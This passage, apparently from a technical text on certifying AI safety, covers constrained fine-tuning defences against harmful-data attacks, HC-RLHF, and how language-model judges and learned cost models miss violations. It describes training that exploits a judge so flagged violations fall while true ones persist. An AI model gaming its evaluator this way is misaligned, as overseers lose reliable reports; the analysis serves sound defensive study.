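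For language models, researchers use such bounds mainly for the loss in predicting the next token. This task needs no separate labels, because the text itself contains the next token, and the training data can run to trillions of tokens. With that much data, a bound can guarantee that a well-compressed model does better than guessing. But the tokens in a document depend on each other, so the bound has to treat whole documents as the samples or use a method designed for dependent data.

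A bound on prediction loss gives little information about how often the model's answers break a requirement. Suppose a dose entry and its explanation take 100 tokens, and the model gets the one token for the dose wrong in 5% of notes. These errors raise its token error rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The bound also applies only to text like the training data, which may include few clinical notes, and it does not cover the model after fine-tuning.

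The same mathematics would work for wrong doses if the model were trained on notes with checked entries, but even the small add-on would need its 550,000 clean answers. Setting aside 299 notes until training is finished gives a certificate for the final model at the same ε and δ, however many weights it has.

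## Training under a chance constraint

A test on 299 fresh notes can keep a bad model out of use, but it cannot improve the model. If the hospital ignores the requirement during training, its models may fail one test after another. The hospital can instead build the requirement into training and keep the fresh notes for the final check.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its dose-table model on notes from a new ward. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it did well before, including refusing dangerous requests, even when the new data are harmless. The hospital could aim for the best accuracy on the new ward's notes, provided that the model gets noticeably worse on at most 5% of the old examples. In September 2026 Entesari and Fazlyab published a training method for this kind of chance constraint.

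### Limiting how many examples get worse

The method uses task data and n safety examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a reply the model should keep giving. For example i, let

Δᵢ = ln(probability of the reply before fine-tuning) − ln(probability of the reply now).

A Δᵢ of 0.1 means the model now gives the recorded reply a probability about 10% lower than before. The constraint allows Δᵢ to exceed a threshold τ on at most a fraction ε of the examples.

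Training changes the weights in small steps and needs to know which direction improves matters. The share of violations doesn't provide this, because a tiny change in the weights usually moves no example across the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each 0 or 1 with a ramp,

max( 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0 ),

which is the function that linked CVaR to the chance constraint earlier, with 1/β in place of t. Its average is never below the share of violations. If g is this average minus ε, keeping g at or below zero enforces the constraint on those n examples.

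An ordinary training step subtracts η∇L from the weights, where L is the loss on the task, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest) and η is the learning rate. The new method subtracts

η( ∇L + λ∇g ), with λ = max( 0, (κg − ∇g·∇L) / ‖∇g‖² ).

If the ordinary step is acceptable, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise the method makes the smallest correction that keeps g from rising faster than a limit set by the constant κ. The experiments use κ = 1/η. To a first approximation, a step can then raise a negative g up to zero, and must bring a positive g back to zero.

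For example, suppose a model has only two weights and is exactly at the limit, so g = 0. The task gradient would move the weights in the direction (2, 0), and g rises fastest in the direction (1, 1). The formula gives λ = 1, so the corrected direction is (1, −1), along which g stays level. The corrected step still improves the task loss, but only half as fast as the original step.

The method adds the safety loss to the task loss with a weight λ that it recalculates at every step. Developers more often use a fixed weight, which they have to tune. Recalculating λ roughly doubles the training time, from 137 to 282 milliseconds per step in one measurement.

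### What the published settings enforce

The main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and ε = 0.05. With these numbers the ramp simplifies to

max( 1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1), 0 ) = 10 × max( Δᵢ, 0 ),

so the constraint requires the average of max(Δᵢ, 0) to be at most 0.005. This is a limit on a mean, and the threshold of 0.1 no longer appears in it. The limit on frequency follows from Markov's inequality, since at most 0.005/0.1 = 5% of the examples can have an increase above 0.1. By the same inequality, at most 1% can have an increase above 0.5, and at most 10% an increase above 0.05.

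The table applies three constraints to four invented outcomes of fine-tuning. The first limits the plain average of Δᵢ to 0.005. The method enforces the second as a substitute for the third, which is the chance constraint.

| Change in loss on the safety examples | Plain average at most 0.005 | Average of increases at most 0.005 | At most 5% above 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All rise by 0.01 | Broken | Broken | Met |
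| 4% rise by 0.11, the rest stay level | Met | Met | Met |
| 1% rise by 2, the rest stay level | Broken | Broken | Met |
| 10% rise by 0.5, the rest fall by 0.1 | Met | Broken | Broken |

The enforced constraint differs from the plain average only in the last row, because it doesn't let improvements cancel regressions. This is an advantage, but a method based on averages could have it too if it ignored improvements.

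Entesari and Fazlyab present their method as an alternative to controlling average risk, citing the earlier proof that a limit μ on the mean loss allows frequent large losses. That proof applies to a violation rate p only if pτ < μ. With μ = 0.005 and τ = 0.1, p must be below 5%, which the chance constraint already permits. A mean limit is therefore too weak only if someone sets it too high. The enforced limit also limits tail losses, because it keeps the CVaR of the worst 5% of examples at or below 0.1.

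The correction to the gradient focuses less on bad cases than Entesari and Fazlyab suggest when they write that it emphasises examples near or above the threshold. At the published settings, the ramp has the same slope for every example whose loss has risen, so an increase of 0.001 counts as much in ∇g as an increase of 5. They also describe an exponential bound, exp(β(Δᵢ − τ)), which at β = 10 would give an increase of 0.2 about 2.7 times the weight of an increase of 0.1, but their experiments use the ramp.

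With a flatter ramp, the model can violate the constraint at the start of training. Before fine-tuning, every Δᵢ is zero, so the average ramp value is 1 − βτ or zero, whichever is larger. With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the model meets the constraint at the start only if β is at least 9.5. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried β = 1, which requires the loss on the safety examples to fall by at least 0.85 on average to meet the constraint. That run ended with slightly fewer harmful replies than the run with β = 10 and about the same accuracy. When they raised ε from 1% to 20%, the share of harmful replies stayed between 30% and 32% with no clear trend, so an operator can't use ε to set the rate of harmful replies.

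### Results with harmful training data

The experiments covered three open models and three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, sorting news by topic, and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on 5,000 safe replies from the BeaverTails dataset to get an "aligned" reference model. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful requests with harmful replies.

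Afterwards each model answered 700 new harmful prompts, and a classifier flagged replies as harmful. The table gives the percentage of flagged replies, averaged over three runs. It includes SafeLoRA and AsFT, the two strongest of the seven competing defences. SafeLoRA edits the weight changes after fine-tuning, and AsFT penalises changes that depart from a direction associated with safety.

| Model and task | Aligned reference | Plain fine-tuning | SafeLoRA | AsFT | Constrained |
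| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, reviews | 35.0 | 54.6 | 36.3 | 37.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, news | 35.0 | 54.5 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics | 35.0 | 63.7 | 35.8 | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, reviews | 54.6 | 67.0 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, news | 54.6 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, mathematics | 54.6 | 68.1 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 54.8 |
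| Llama-3.1-8B, reviews | 78.6 | 91.0 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 78.6 | 91.5 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 78.6 | 89.4 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

The constrained method kept harm close to the reference level in all nine cases, while plain fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. Harm also rose less with the constraint as the attack got stronger. When the harmful share of the reviews data rose from 5% to 50%, the flagged share for Qwen-3.5-4B went from 31% to 34% with the constraint and from 43% to 55% without it.

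The method had the lowest harm rate in only four of the nine cases, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms the baselines" is too strong for harm alone. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the results are even less favourable on the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm score, which Entesari and Fazlyab chose to track the tail. It rose from 0.78 in the reference model to between 0.82 and 0.86 under the constraint, and both SafeLoRA and AsFT did better on all three tasks.

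The stronger argument for the method is that its models learned more of the task at a similar level of harm. In mathematics they solved 27%, 33% and 27% of the problems (in the order of the table), compared with 14%, 26% and 21% for the better of SafeLoRA and AsFT. These averages are uncertain, because each run used 200 test questions and the three runs for Qwen-3.5-4B had a standard deviation of 11 points. The constraint also greatly reduced accuracy there, since plain fine-tuning reached 63%. On the two classification tasks, the method's accuracy was at most seven points below the best competitor's.

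None of the experiments applied the same gradient correction to a limit on the plain average, so the results support the method as a whole but can't show how much of the benefit comes from how it counts violations.

Another limit of the approach is that the constraint only restricts how much worse the model gets, so a model that already gives harmful replies to most prompts can satisfy it. The reference level of harmful replies was 79% for the aligned Llama model and 55% for the original model before the alignment step.

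### From training examples to new prompts

A model that satisfied the constraint exactly on all 5,000 examples would still have no certificate for new prompts, because training used those examples to choose its weights. The same problem arose with the hospital's 20 prompts, and the scenario theorem can't solve it for a neural network.

Each training step also estimates g and its gradient from only ten of the 5,000 examples. If 5% of the examples violate the threshold, a batch of ten will include no violations 60% of the time. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the method's guarantee of staying inside the permitted region requires exact values, and suggest adding a safety margin to g. The experiments also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so a step can raise g even when the corrected gradient would not. The published tables report harm and accuracy,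 but not the final share of safety examples above τ.

The constraint also applies to the probability of one recorded reply, which is only loosely related to harm. A model can become less likely to use the exact wording of a recorded refusal and still refuse. It can also stay about as likely to use that wording but become more likely to comply when it gives a different reply.

The two diverged in an experiment where Entesari and Fazlyab applied the constraint to models that had gone through Antibody, a different alignment method. The Qwen-3.5-4B reference model gave harmful replies to 20% of the prompts, and the rate rose to 38% after constrained fine-tuning on film reviews. They suggest that the loss on recorded replies doesn't capture all of the safety that Antibody adds, and that τ may need to be smaller for this reference model.

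The hospital could easily certify the constraint itself, because computing Δᵢ takes no human grading. With 1,000 held-out safety examples, it could certify, with δ = 5%, that Δᵢ exceeds τ on at most 5% of safety examples if Δᵢ exceeded τ on no more than 38 of the 1,000. To certify the rate of harmful replies, the hospital would have to generate replies and have someone judge them.

### Seldonian algorithms

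A *Seldonian algorithm* includes such a held-out test in the training procedure. Thomas and colleagues introduced the framework in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses another part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the old model. The user chooses δ, the maximum allowed probability that the algorithm returns a model that exceeds the limit.

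*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, then adjusts the language model to raise the reward its replies receive. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added a second model, trained on judgements of which reply is more harmful, that gives each reply a score for harmfulness, called a cost. Safe RLHF maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit μ, but it gives no confidence level for the result.

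In the new version, called HC-RLHF, the candidate has to satisfy a stricter condition during training:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ μ.

The second term is a safety margin that makes the candidate more likely to pass the test, like the one suggested for conformal predictive programming. K is the sum of four times the ordinary statistical margin for one training batch and twice the margin for the test sample. The test then applies Student's t bound to the candidate's costs on the held-out prompts:

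upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √n.

With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 10%, as in the experiments, the added margin is only about 0.02 standard deviations.

#### A bound on the mean

This guarantee bounds the mean cost but doesn't limit how often the model gives a harmful reply. Suppose 90% of replies have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 20. The mean is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though one reply in ten is very harmful. Markov's inequality can't turn the bound on the mean into a bound on the frequency of harmful replies, because costs can be negative.

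Zero also has no fixed meaning on this scale. The cost model learns only from comparisons, so adding the same number to every cost would not change its predictions. Safe RLHF trained its cost model to put harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below, but Chittepu and colleagues left out this step.

The t bound is exact only if the sample average has a normal distribution. This is a good approximation for 4,000 ordinary scores, but it can fail when rare replies have very high costs. If one reply in 10,000 has such a cost, there is a 67% chance that the test contains none. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version with Hoeffding's bound, which doesn't assume a normal distribution but requires a known range for the costs. If costs run from −20 to 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the Hoeffding margin is about 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t bound.

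The hospital could make the guarantee about the frequency of harmful replies by having a judge mark each test reply as harmful or not and applying the exact binomial bound. With 4,000 replies, it could certify a violation rate of at most 1% at δ = 5% if the judge found no more than 29 harmful ones. Training could still use the cost model.

#### The reported trials

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each time with 1,000 training prompts resampled from the same data. With μ = 0 and δ = 10%, every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. The trials were not independent, because they resampled the same data. Even if they had been, zero failures in 30 would only put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, which barely supports the guaranteed 10%. There were also no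 bad candidates for the test to reject, so the experiment provides more evidence about the margin used in training than about the test.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B at five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run.

The stricter condition didn't seem to make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini rated the HC-RLHF reply more helpful 55 times and the Safe RLHF reply more helpful 30 times, with 15 ties. It rated the HC-RLHF reply more harmless 46 times and the Safe RLHF reply more harmless 29 times. If the two models were equally harmless, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

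### Constraints applied when the model answers

A system can also enforce a constraint after training, when it chooses a response. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, April 2025) describes such a method. The system looks for the best response whose probability of breaking a rule, given a safety classifier's output, is at most ε.

The system estimates that probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose the classifier labels 2% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones as "harmless", and the user believes that 10% of all candidate replies are harmful. A reply labelled "harmless" is then harmful with probability 0.002/(0.002 + 0.81), or 0.25%, which meets a limit of 1%. If half of the candidate replies were actually harmful, the probability would be 2.2%, above the limit. The guarantee therefore depends on the user's estimate of the share of candidate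 replies that are harmful.

It also depends on the examples used to measure the classifier. Kim and colleagues also let these examples influence training, so they are no longer an independent sample. To compensate, the method uses the least favourable output within a distance ξ of the classifier's actual output. For instance, if the classifier scores a harmful reply 2.0 for "harmful" and 1.5 for "harmless", a distance of 0.4 is enough to reverse the order, so the method counts the reply as a possible miss.

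The proof requires ξ to be "sufficiently large". The required size depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change between similar inputs and on how well the examples cover the inputs that occur in use. Both are hard to establish for text. If the hospital makes ξ very large to be safe, every example becomes a possible miss and no reply can pass. Testing the classifier on examples kept out of training would avoid the problem but would leave fewer examples to train on.

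Kim and colleagues also prove that the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to ε. They say this is, as far as they know, the first scaling law proved in AI safety research. The number of examples needed for the zero-failure rule is also inversely proportional to ε.

#### Limiting departures from a safe model

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a model that already meets the requirement and limit how far a new one may depart from it. If P₀ is the safe model's probability for an answer and P₁ the new model's, the combined system gives the answer a probability proportional to

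min( P₁, c × P₀ ).

The cap c controls how much freedom the new model has. Suppose a note has three possible entries:

| Entry | Safe model | New model | Combined, c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 9% | 30% | 45% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 5% |

If C is the only wrong entry, the combined system is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 50% for the new model. A very small cap reproduces the safe model, and a very large one reproduces the new model. To produce an answer, the system can draw from the new model and accept the draw with probability min(1, cP₀/P₁), repeating until it accepts one. In this example that takes 2.5 draws on average.

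The hospital can choose the cap, c, using already graded answers from the safe model. It weights each answer by how often the combined system would give it relative to the safe model, so a C in those data counts five times. This is importance sampling again, but the cap prevents the large weights that made certificates difficult in the work on rare harmful answers. The method raises c from its lowest value and stops before the weighted average loss, including an allowance for the worst possible new answer, exceeds ε.

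This is a limit on expected loss, and it becomes a limit on frequency when the loss is 0 or 1. In that case, for ε below one half, the theorem gives

expected violation rate ≤ ε + (1 − ε) × s,

where s measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration answer were different. At ε = 5%, a value of s = 1% raises the bound to about 6%, and s = 10% raises it to 14.5%. As with split conformal prediction, the guarantee is an average over prompts and calibration sets, so it has no δ.

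The theorem assumes that the safe model meets the limit, that the prompts don't change, and that the system can compute both models' probabilities for any answer. It also requires exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate in practice. Long answers are also a problem. If the new model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 14,000 times more probable, so a moderate cap would suppress most of what the new model learned.

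They tested policy control with a language model of only 14 million parameters, which proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of a molecular design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules. The cap kept the rate of violations near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The paper's medical question-answering experiment used a related method that filters claims from finished answers, so it did not test policy control on ordinary text.

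### Guarantees for new prompts

The last row of the table is the separate test from earlier sections, which the hospital can add to any of the four methods.

| Method | What it constrains | Data | Guarantee for new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Average increase in loss, which also limits the share of examples above τ | Safety examples used in training, ten at a time | None |
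| Chittepu and colleagues | Mean of a learned cost | Prompts kept out of training | Mean cost is within the limit, with error probability δ, if the sample average is normal; no limit on frequency |
| Kim and colleagues | Probability that a response breaks a rule, given a classifier's output | Labelled examples that also influence training | Probability is at most ε, if ξ is large enough and the user's estimate of how common harmful replies are is right |
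| Prinster and colleagues | Expected loss, which is a frequency for losses of 0 or 1 | Graded answers from a safe model | Expected loss is at most ε plus a stability term, averaged over prompts and calibration sets |
| Any training method, then a separate test | Violation rate | 299 fresh answers, all without a violation | Violation rate is at most 1%, with δ = 5% |

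## Checking the labels the guarantee rests on

A test on 299 fresh answers certifies a violation rate of at most 1% only if the judge catches every violation. A pharmacist may come close, but many evaluators now use a second language model as the judge because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply. The test then puts an upper bound on how often the judge flags an answer, and the hospital has to work out from this how high the true violation rate could be.

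### From flagged answers to violations

A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags an answer that is a violation. Its *specificity*, c, is the probability that it passes an answer that isn't. (Papers that measure accuracy often count correct answers as the positive cases, which swaps the two terms.) If v is the violation rate, the flags consist of the violations the judge catches plus its false alarms:

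flag rate = s × v + (1 − c) × (1 − v).

Solving for v gives

v = (flag rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose the hospital's judge flags 80% of violations and no acceptable answers, so the flag rate is 0.8v, where v is the violation rate. If the judge flags none of 299 answers, the flag rate is at most 1% (at δ = 5%), and the violation rate is at most 1%/0.8 = 1.25%. To certify a violation rate of at most 1%, the hospital needs 373 answers without a flag.

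In practice the hospital has to estimate the sensitivity too. Suppose a pharmacist has collected 50 violations and the judge catches 40 of them. The hospital can split δ evenly, giving each exact bound an error probability of 2.5%. The sensitivity is then at least 66.3%, and the flag rate after 299 answers without a flag is at most 1.23%. Both bounds hold with probability at least 95%, so the certified limit on the violation rate becomes 1.23%/0.663, or 1.85%. To certify a limit of 1%, the hospital now needs 555 answers without a flag.

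This bound remains valid if the judge raises false alarms, because false alarms can only add flags. But they make the test hard to pass. If the judge flags 2% of sound answers, even a system that never makes an error has only a 0.2% chance of producing 299 answers without a flag. The simplest remedy is for a pharmacist to read the flagged answers, perhaps six to eight of the 299, and remove the false alarms.

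Subtracting an estimated false-alarm rate is riskier, because most flags are false alarms when violations are rare. With a true violation rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the judge flags 2.8% of answers. If the hospital estimates the specificity at 97%, the formula gives a violation rate of −0.3%. The same problem appears in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measures how often models recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

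### When a judge saves human work

The 50 audited violations have to be representative of the violations the tested system makes. The hospital can't take them from answers the judge has flagged, since the judge's sensitivity on those is 100% by definition. It could plant errors by changing doses in correct entries, but the judge may catch planted errors more or less often than the model's own.

The pharmacist also shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. The labelling form in the catalogue study displayed them, which, according to the paper, pulls labels towards the judge's view. Suppose the judge catches 40 violations and misses 10, and the pharmacist, reassured by the verdict, overlooks five of those 10. The measured sensitivity is then 40/45, or 89%, instead of 80%. The estimate will also be too high if the hospital used the same 50 violations to improve the judge's instructions.

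A representative sample takes a lot of expert reading. If 1% of answers contain a violation, a pharmacist has to read about 5,000 random answers to find 50, while 299 answers without a violation would have certified the system directly.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, worked out when a judge is worth using. Their test estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and applies them to a much larger sample that only the judge has labelled. Write f for the false-alarm rate, 1 − c. A system exactly at the tolerance has a flag rate of ε′ = f + (s − f)ε. The test certifies the system if the observed flag rate is below

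ε′ − z × √( ε′(1 − ε′)/N + ε² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − ε)² f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

where N is the number of machine-labelled answers, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of human-labelled violations and sound answers, and z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. The three terms under the root allow for chance in the flag rate, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated false-alarm rate.

Even with unlimited machine labels, this test can be less likely to certify a good system than a test that uses the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the machine labels help. If the tolerance is 1% and the true violation rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches 95% of violations meets the condition only if it flags fewer than about 0.36% of sound answers. If the tolerance is 25%, which they used in simulations, and the true rate is 12.5%, the same judge can flag up to about 9.6% of sound answers and still help.

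The paper's abstract claims a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem allows the error probability to exceed δ by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. This excess can matter when violations are rare. If the judge catches all five violations in a small sample, the formula sets the judge's sensitivity to exactly 100%, whereas the exact lower bound at 97.5% confidence is 48%. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases.

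### Reusing a judge's error rates

A judge can still save a lot of work if the hospital measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them for every later version of the model, but this is safe only if those rates stay the same.

A judge's sensitivity usually varies with the kind of error. Suppose 80% of the audited violations are wrong drug names and 20% are outdated doses, and the judge catches 95% of the wrong names but only 20% of the outdated doses. Its overall sensitivity is 80%. If the next version of the model gets every drug name right but still gives outdated doses, the judge's sensitivity falls to 20%. If the judge then flags none of 299 answers, the upper bound on the violation rate is 5%, not the 1.25% calculated from the overall sensitivity.

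*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured such variation on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. It used J = s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers from the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, J was 0.52 in mathematics and 0.38 in biology. For Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, J was 0.09. The correction divides by J, so at J = 0.1 a one-percentage-point error in specificity can move the estimated violation rate by about ten points.

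A judge may also make the same mistakes as the tested model. If both read "reduce prednisolone from 40 mg to 30 mg" as an order for 40 mg, the judge will approve the model's error. An audit of the tested model's own violations would reveal this, provided that the pharmacist reads the note correctly, but measuring the judge's sensitivity on planted errors or another model's errors wouldn't.

The judge's error rates are least likely to carry over when developers have trained the model with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Suppose a model breaks the requirement on 10% of notes and the judge flags 80% of those violations. Suppose training then removes 95% of the violations the judge can detect and none of the others. The flag rate falls from 8% to 0.4%, and correcting for the original 80% sensitivity gives an estimated violation rate of 0.5%. The true rate is 2.4%, because the violations the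 judge missed still affect 2% of notes, and the judge's sensitivity is now only 17%.

This can happen without any deception by the model. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough, and gives the example of optimised code that passes every supplied test but has a bug on an untested input. Fresh prompts don't help if the same judge grades the answers. For example, the safety test by Chittepu and colleagues requires unbiased cost estimates, and a learned cost model that training has exploited will underestimate costs. Using the judge to filter the system's answers has a similar effect, since a judge with consistent verdicts will never flag an answer it has already approved.

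### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the judge's error rates to stay constant. It combines many machine labels with a few human labels on a random sample of the same system's answers. If ŷ is the judge's label and y is the pharmacist's, the estimate is

v̂ = average of ŷ over N machine-labelled answers + average of (y − ŷ) over n human-labelled answers.

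The second average corrects the judge's bias, whatever its cause, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate. Suppose the judge flags 270 of 10,000 answers, or 2.7%. In a separate sample of 500, the pharmacist finds 10 violations and the judge flags 13 answers. The correction is (10 − 13)/500, or −0.6 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.1%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the pharmacist disagree. If eight of the judge's 13 flags were right, it made seven mistakes (two misses and five false alarms). The standard error is then 0.55 points, compared with 0.63 for the 500 human labels alone. The 10,000 machine labels improve precision about as much as 140 more human labels would.

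A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much weight to give the judge:

v̂ = average of y over n + λ × (average of ŷ over N − average of ŷ over n).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The variance here is smallest when λ is about 0.58, which lowers the standard error to 0.46 points, as if the pharmacist had labelled about 925 answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that in large samples even ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

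In the biology part of Fiedler's experiment, two judges compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The shared correction used one set of error rates for both models, while PPI++ used human labels for each.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
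| Shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error much worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident that the wrong model was better. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the better model's lead. Across two labelling budgets and two judges, three of its four intervals excluded the true lead. In mathematics, where the models were nearly tied, PPI++'s estimates were within about a point of the true difference, while the shared correction showed Gemma six to nine points behind. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

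PPI saves no human labels in certifying a strict tolerance when nobody finds a violation. Suppose the judge flags none of 10,000 answers. A judge that never flags anything would produce the same result, so without separate evidence of the judge's sensitivity, the hospital still needs 299 clean human labels to certify the 1% tolerance. PPI is more useful for estimating common failures or graded scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of PPI assume the evaluator chooses which answers to label without looking at earlier results.

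### Judges that abstain

Jung and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a judge should abstain when its confidence is low, with a guarantee on how often its remaining verdicts agree with people. The threshold methods described earlier can provide this guarantee if the evaluator treats the judge as the model and the human label as the right answer. People then grade the answers the judge abstains on.

Agreement is a useful measure when both verdicts are common, for instance when a judge picks the better of two replies. It is much less useful when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, a judge that passes everything agrees with the pharmacist 99% of the time.

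The hospital could still use a very strict agreement guarantee, but it would need more human labels than certifying the system directly. Among the answers the judge grades, the violation rate is at most the flag rate plus the disagreement rate, so limiting each to 0.5% would certify a violation rate of at most 1%. Showing that disagreement is at most 0.5%, using half of δ, takes 736 human labels with no disagreements, while certifying the system directly takes 299 labels.

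### Dependence created by proxy labels

Machine labels can also break the assumption that test results are independent. Suppose a hospital trains a judge on 100 notes labelled by a pharmacist, then uses it to grade 5,000 other notes. The tested system is wrong on 2% of notes, always by entering an outdated dose, and the judge can catch this mistake only if its training notes include an example. The probability that they include none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If so, the judge flags nothing, and the usual calculation certifies a violation rate of at most 0.06%.

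So at least 13% of such tests end in a false certificate, although the hospital chose δ = 5%. Grading 50,000 notes wouldn't help, because every label depends on the same 100 training notes.

*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, identifies this kind of dependence as a critical failure mode of methods that train models under probabilistic constraints. It warns that inferred feedback and learned evaluators can make a system appear certified while it violates its safety constraints. *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment* makes a related argument about training pipelines that combine human labels with AI feedback. Both papers derive sufficient conditions for recovering a valid certificate.

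The independence assumption in *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on substitute datasets, gives one sufficient arrangement. The evaluator builds the judge, trains the model and chooses thresholds before drawing the audit sample, and none of those steps uses the sample. In the example, the hospital would freeze the judge before measuring its sensitivity on new violations labelled by a pharmacist. Given the frozen judge, its labels on randomly drawn notes are independent again, and the bound on its sensitivity accounts for what it failed to learn.

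### Testing against many sampled requirements

In October 2026 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed testing a model against many imperfect criteria instead of one. Each criterion, which they call a proxy, consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a limit τ on the average loss. For example, one proxy might limit wrong doses on insulin notes and another wrong units on children's notes. The evaluator draws proxies at random from a large population, including some not used in training.

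The simplest of their tests accepts a model only if it passes every sampled proxy. It uses

k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples per proxy and n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε proxies,

both rounded up. Passing certifies, with error probability δ, that the model exceeds the limit by more than a margin γ on at most a share ε of all proxies. With ε, γ and δ all at 5%, this takes 120 proxies with 139 examples each, or 16,680 graded examples. With ε and γ at 1%, it takes 600 proxies and about 2.1 million examples.

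The proof resembles the calculation for an imperfect judge. By Hoeffding's inequality, k examples give the test at least a 50% chance of detecting a proxy that the model fails by more than γ. Because its sensitivity could be as low as 50%, the test needs about twice as many proxies as the zero-failure rule. Unlike the sensitivity of the hospital's judge, this bound follows from the mathematics and needs no audit. A model that only just meets every limit will fail many proxies by chance, so the test can be hard to pass.

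Drawing new proxies is a reasonable defence against a model that has learned to satisfy one particular judge, but the certificate covers only the population of proxies the evaluator draws from. If an AI system writes all the proxies and none tests changes of dose, the model can pass all 600 and still enter outdated doses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who report no experiments, suggest using an AI system to generate proxies and list coverage and shared blind spots as open problems.

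### Requirements without an agreed label

Sensitivity and specificity have no clear meaning if people disagree about what counts as a violation. A pharmacist can look up the right dose, but there is no reference for checking whether a summary leaves out anything important. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbot replies. With only one human label per comparison, we can't tell how many of the other 32% are errors by GPT-5.2 and how many are comparisons on which a second person would also have disagreed with the first.

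An evaluator can still get a valid certificate by defining a violation as an output that a given labelling procedure flags. Suppose 10% of summaries are debatable, each rater independently objects to each debatable summary with probability 30%, and no rater objects to the rest.

| A summary is a violation if | Violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| One randomly chosen rater objects | 3.0% |
| At least two of three raters object | 2.2% |
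| Any of three raters objects | 6.6% |
| All three raters object | 0.3% |

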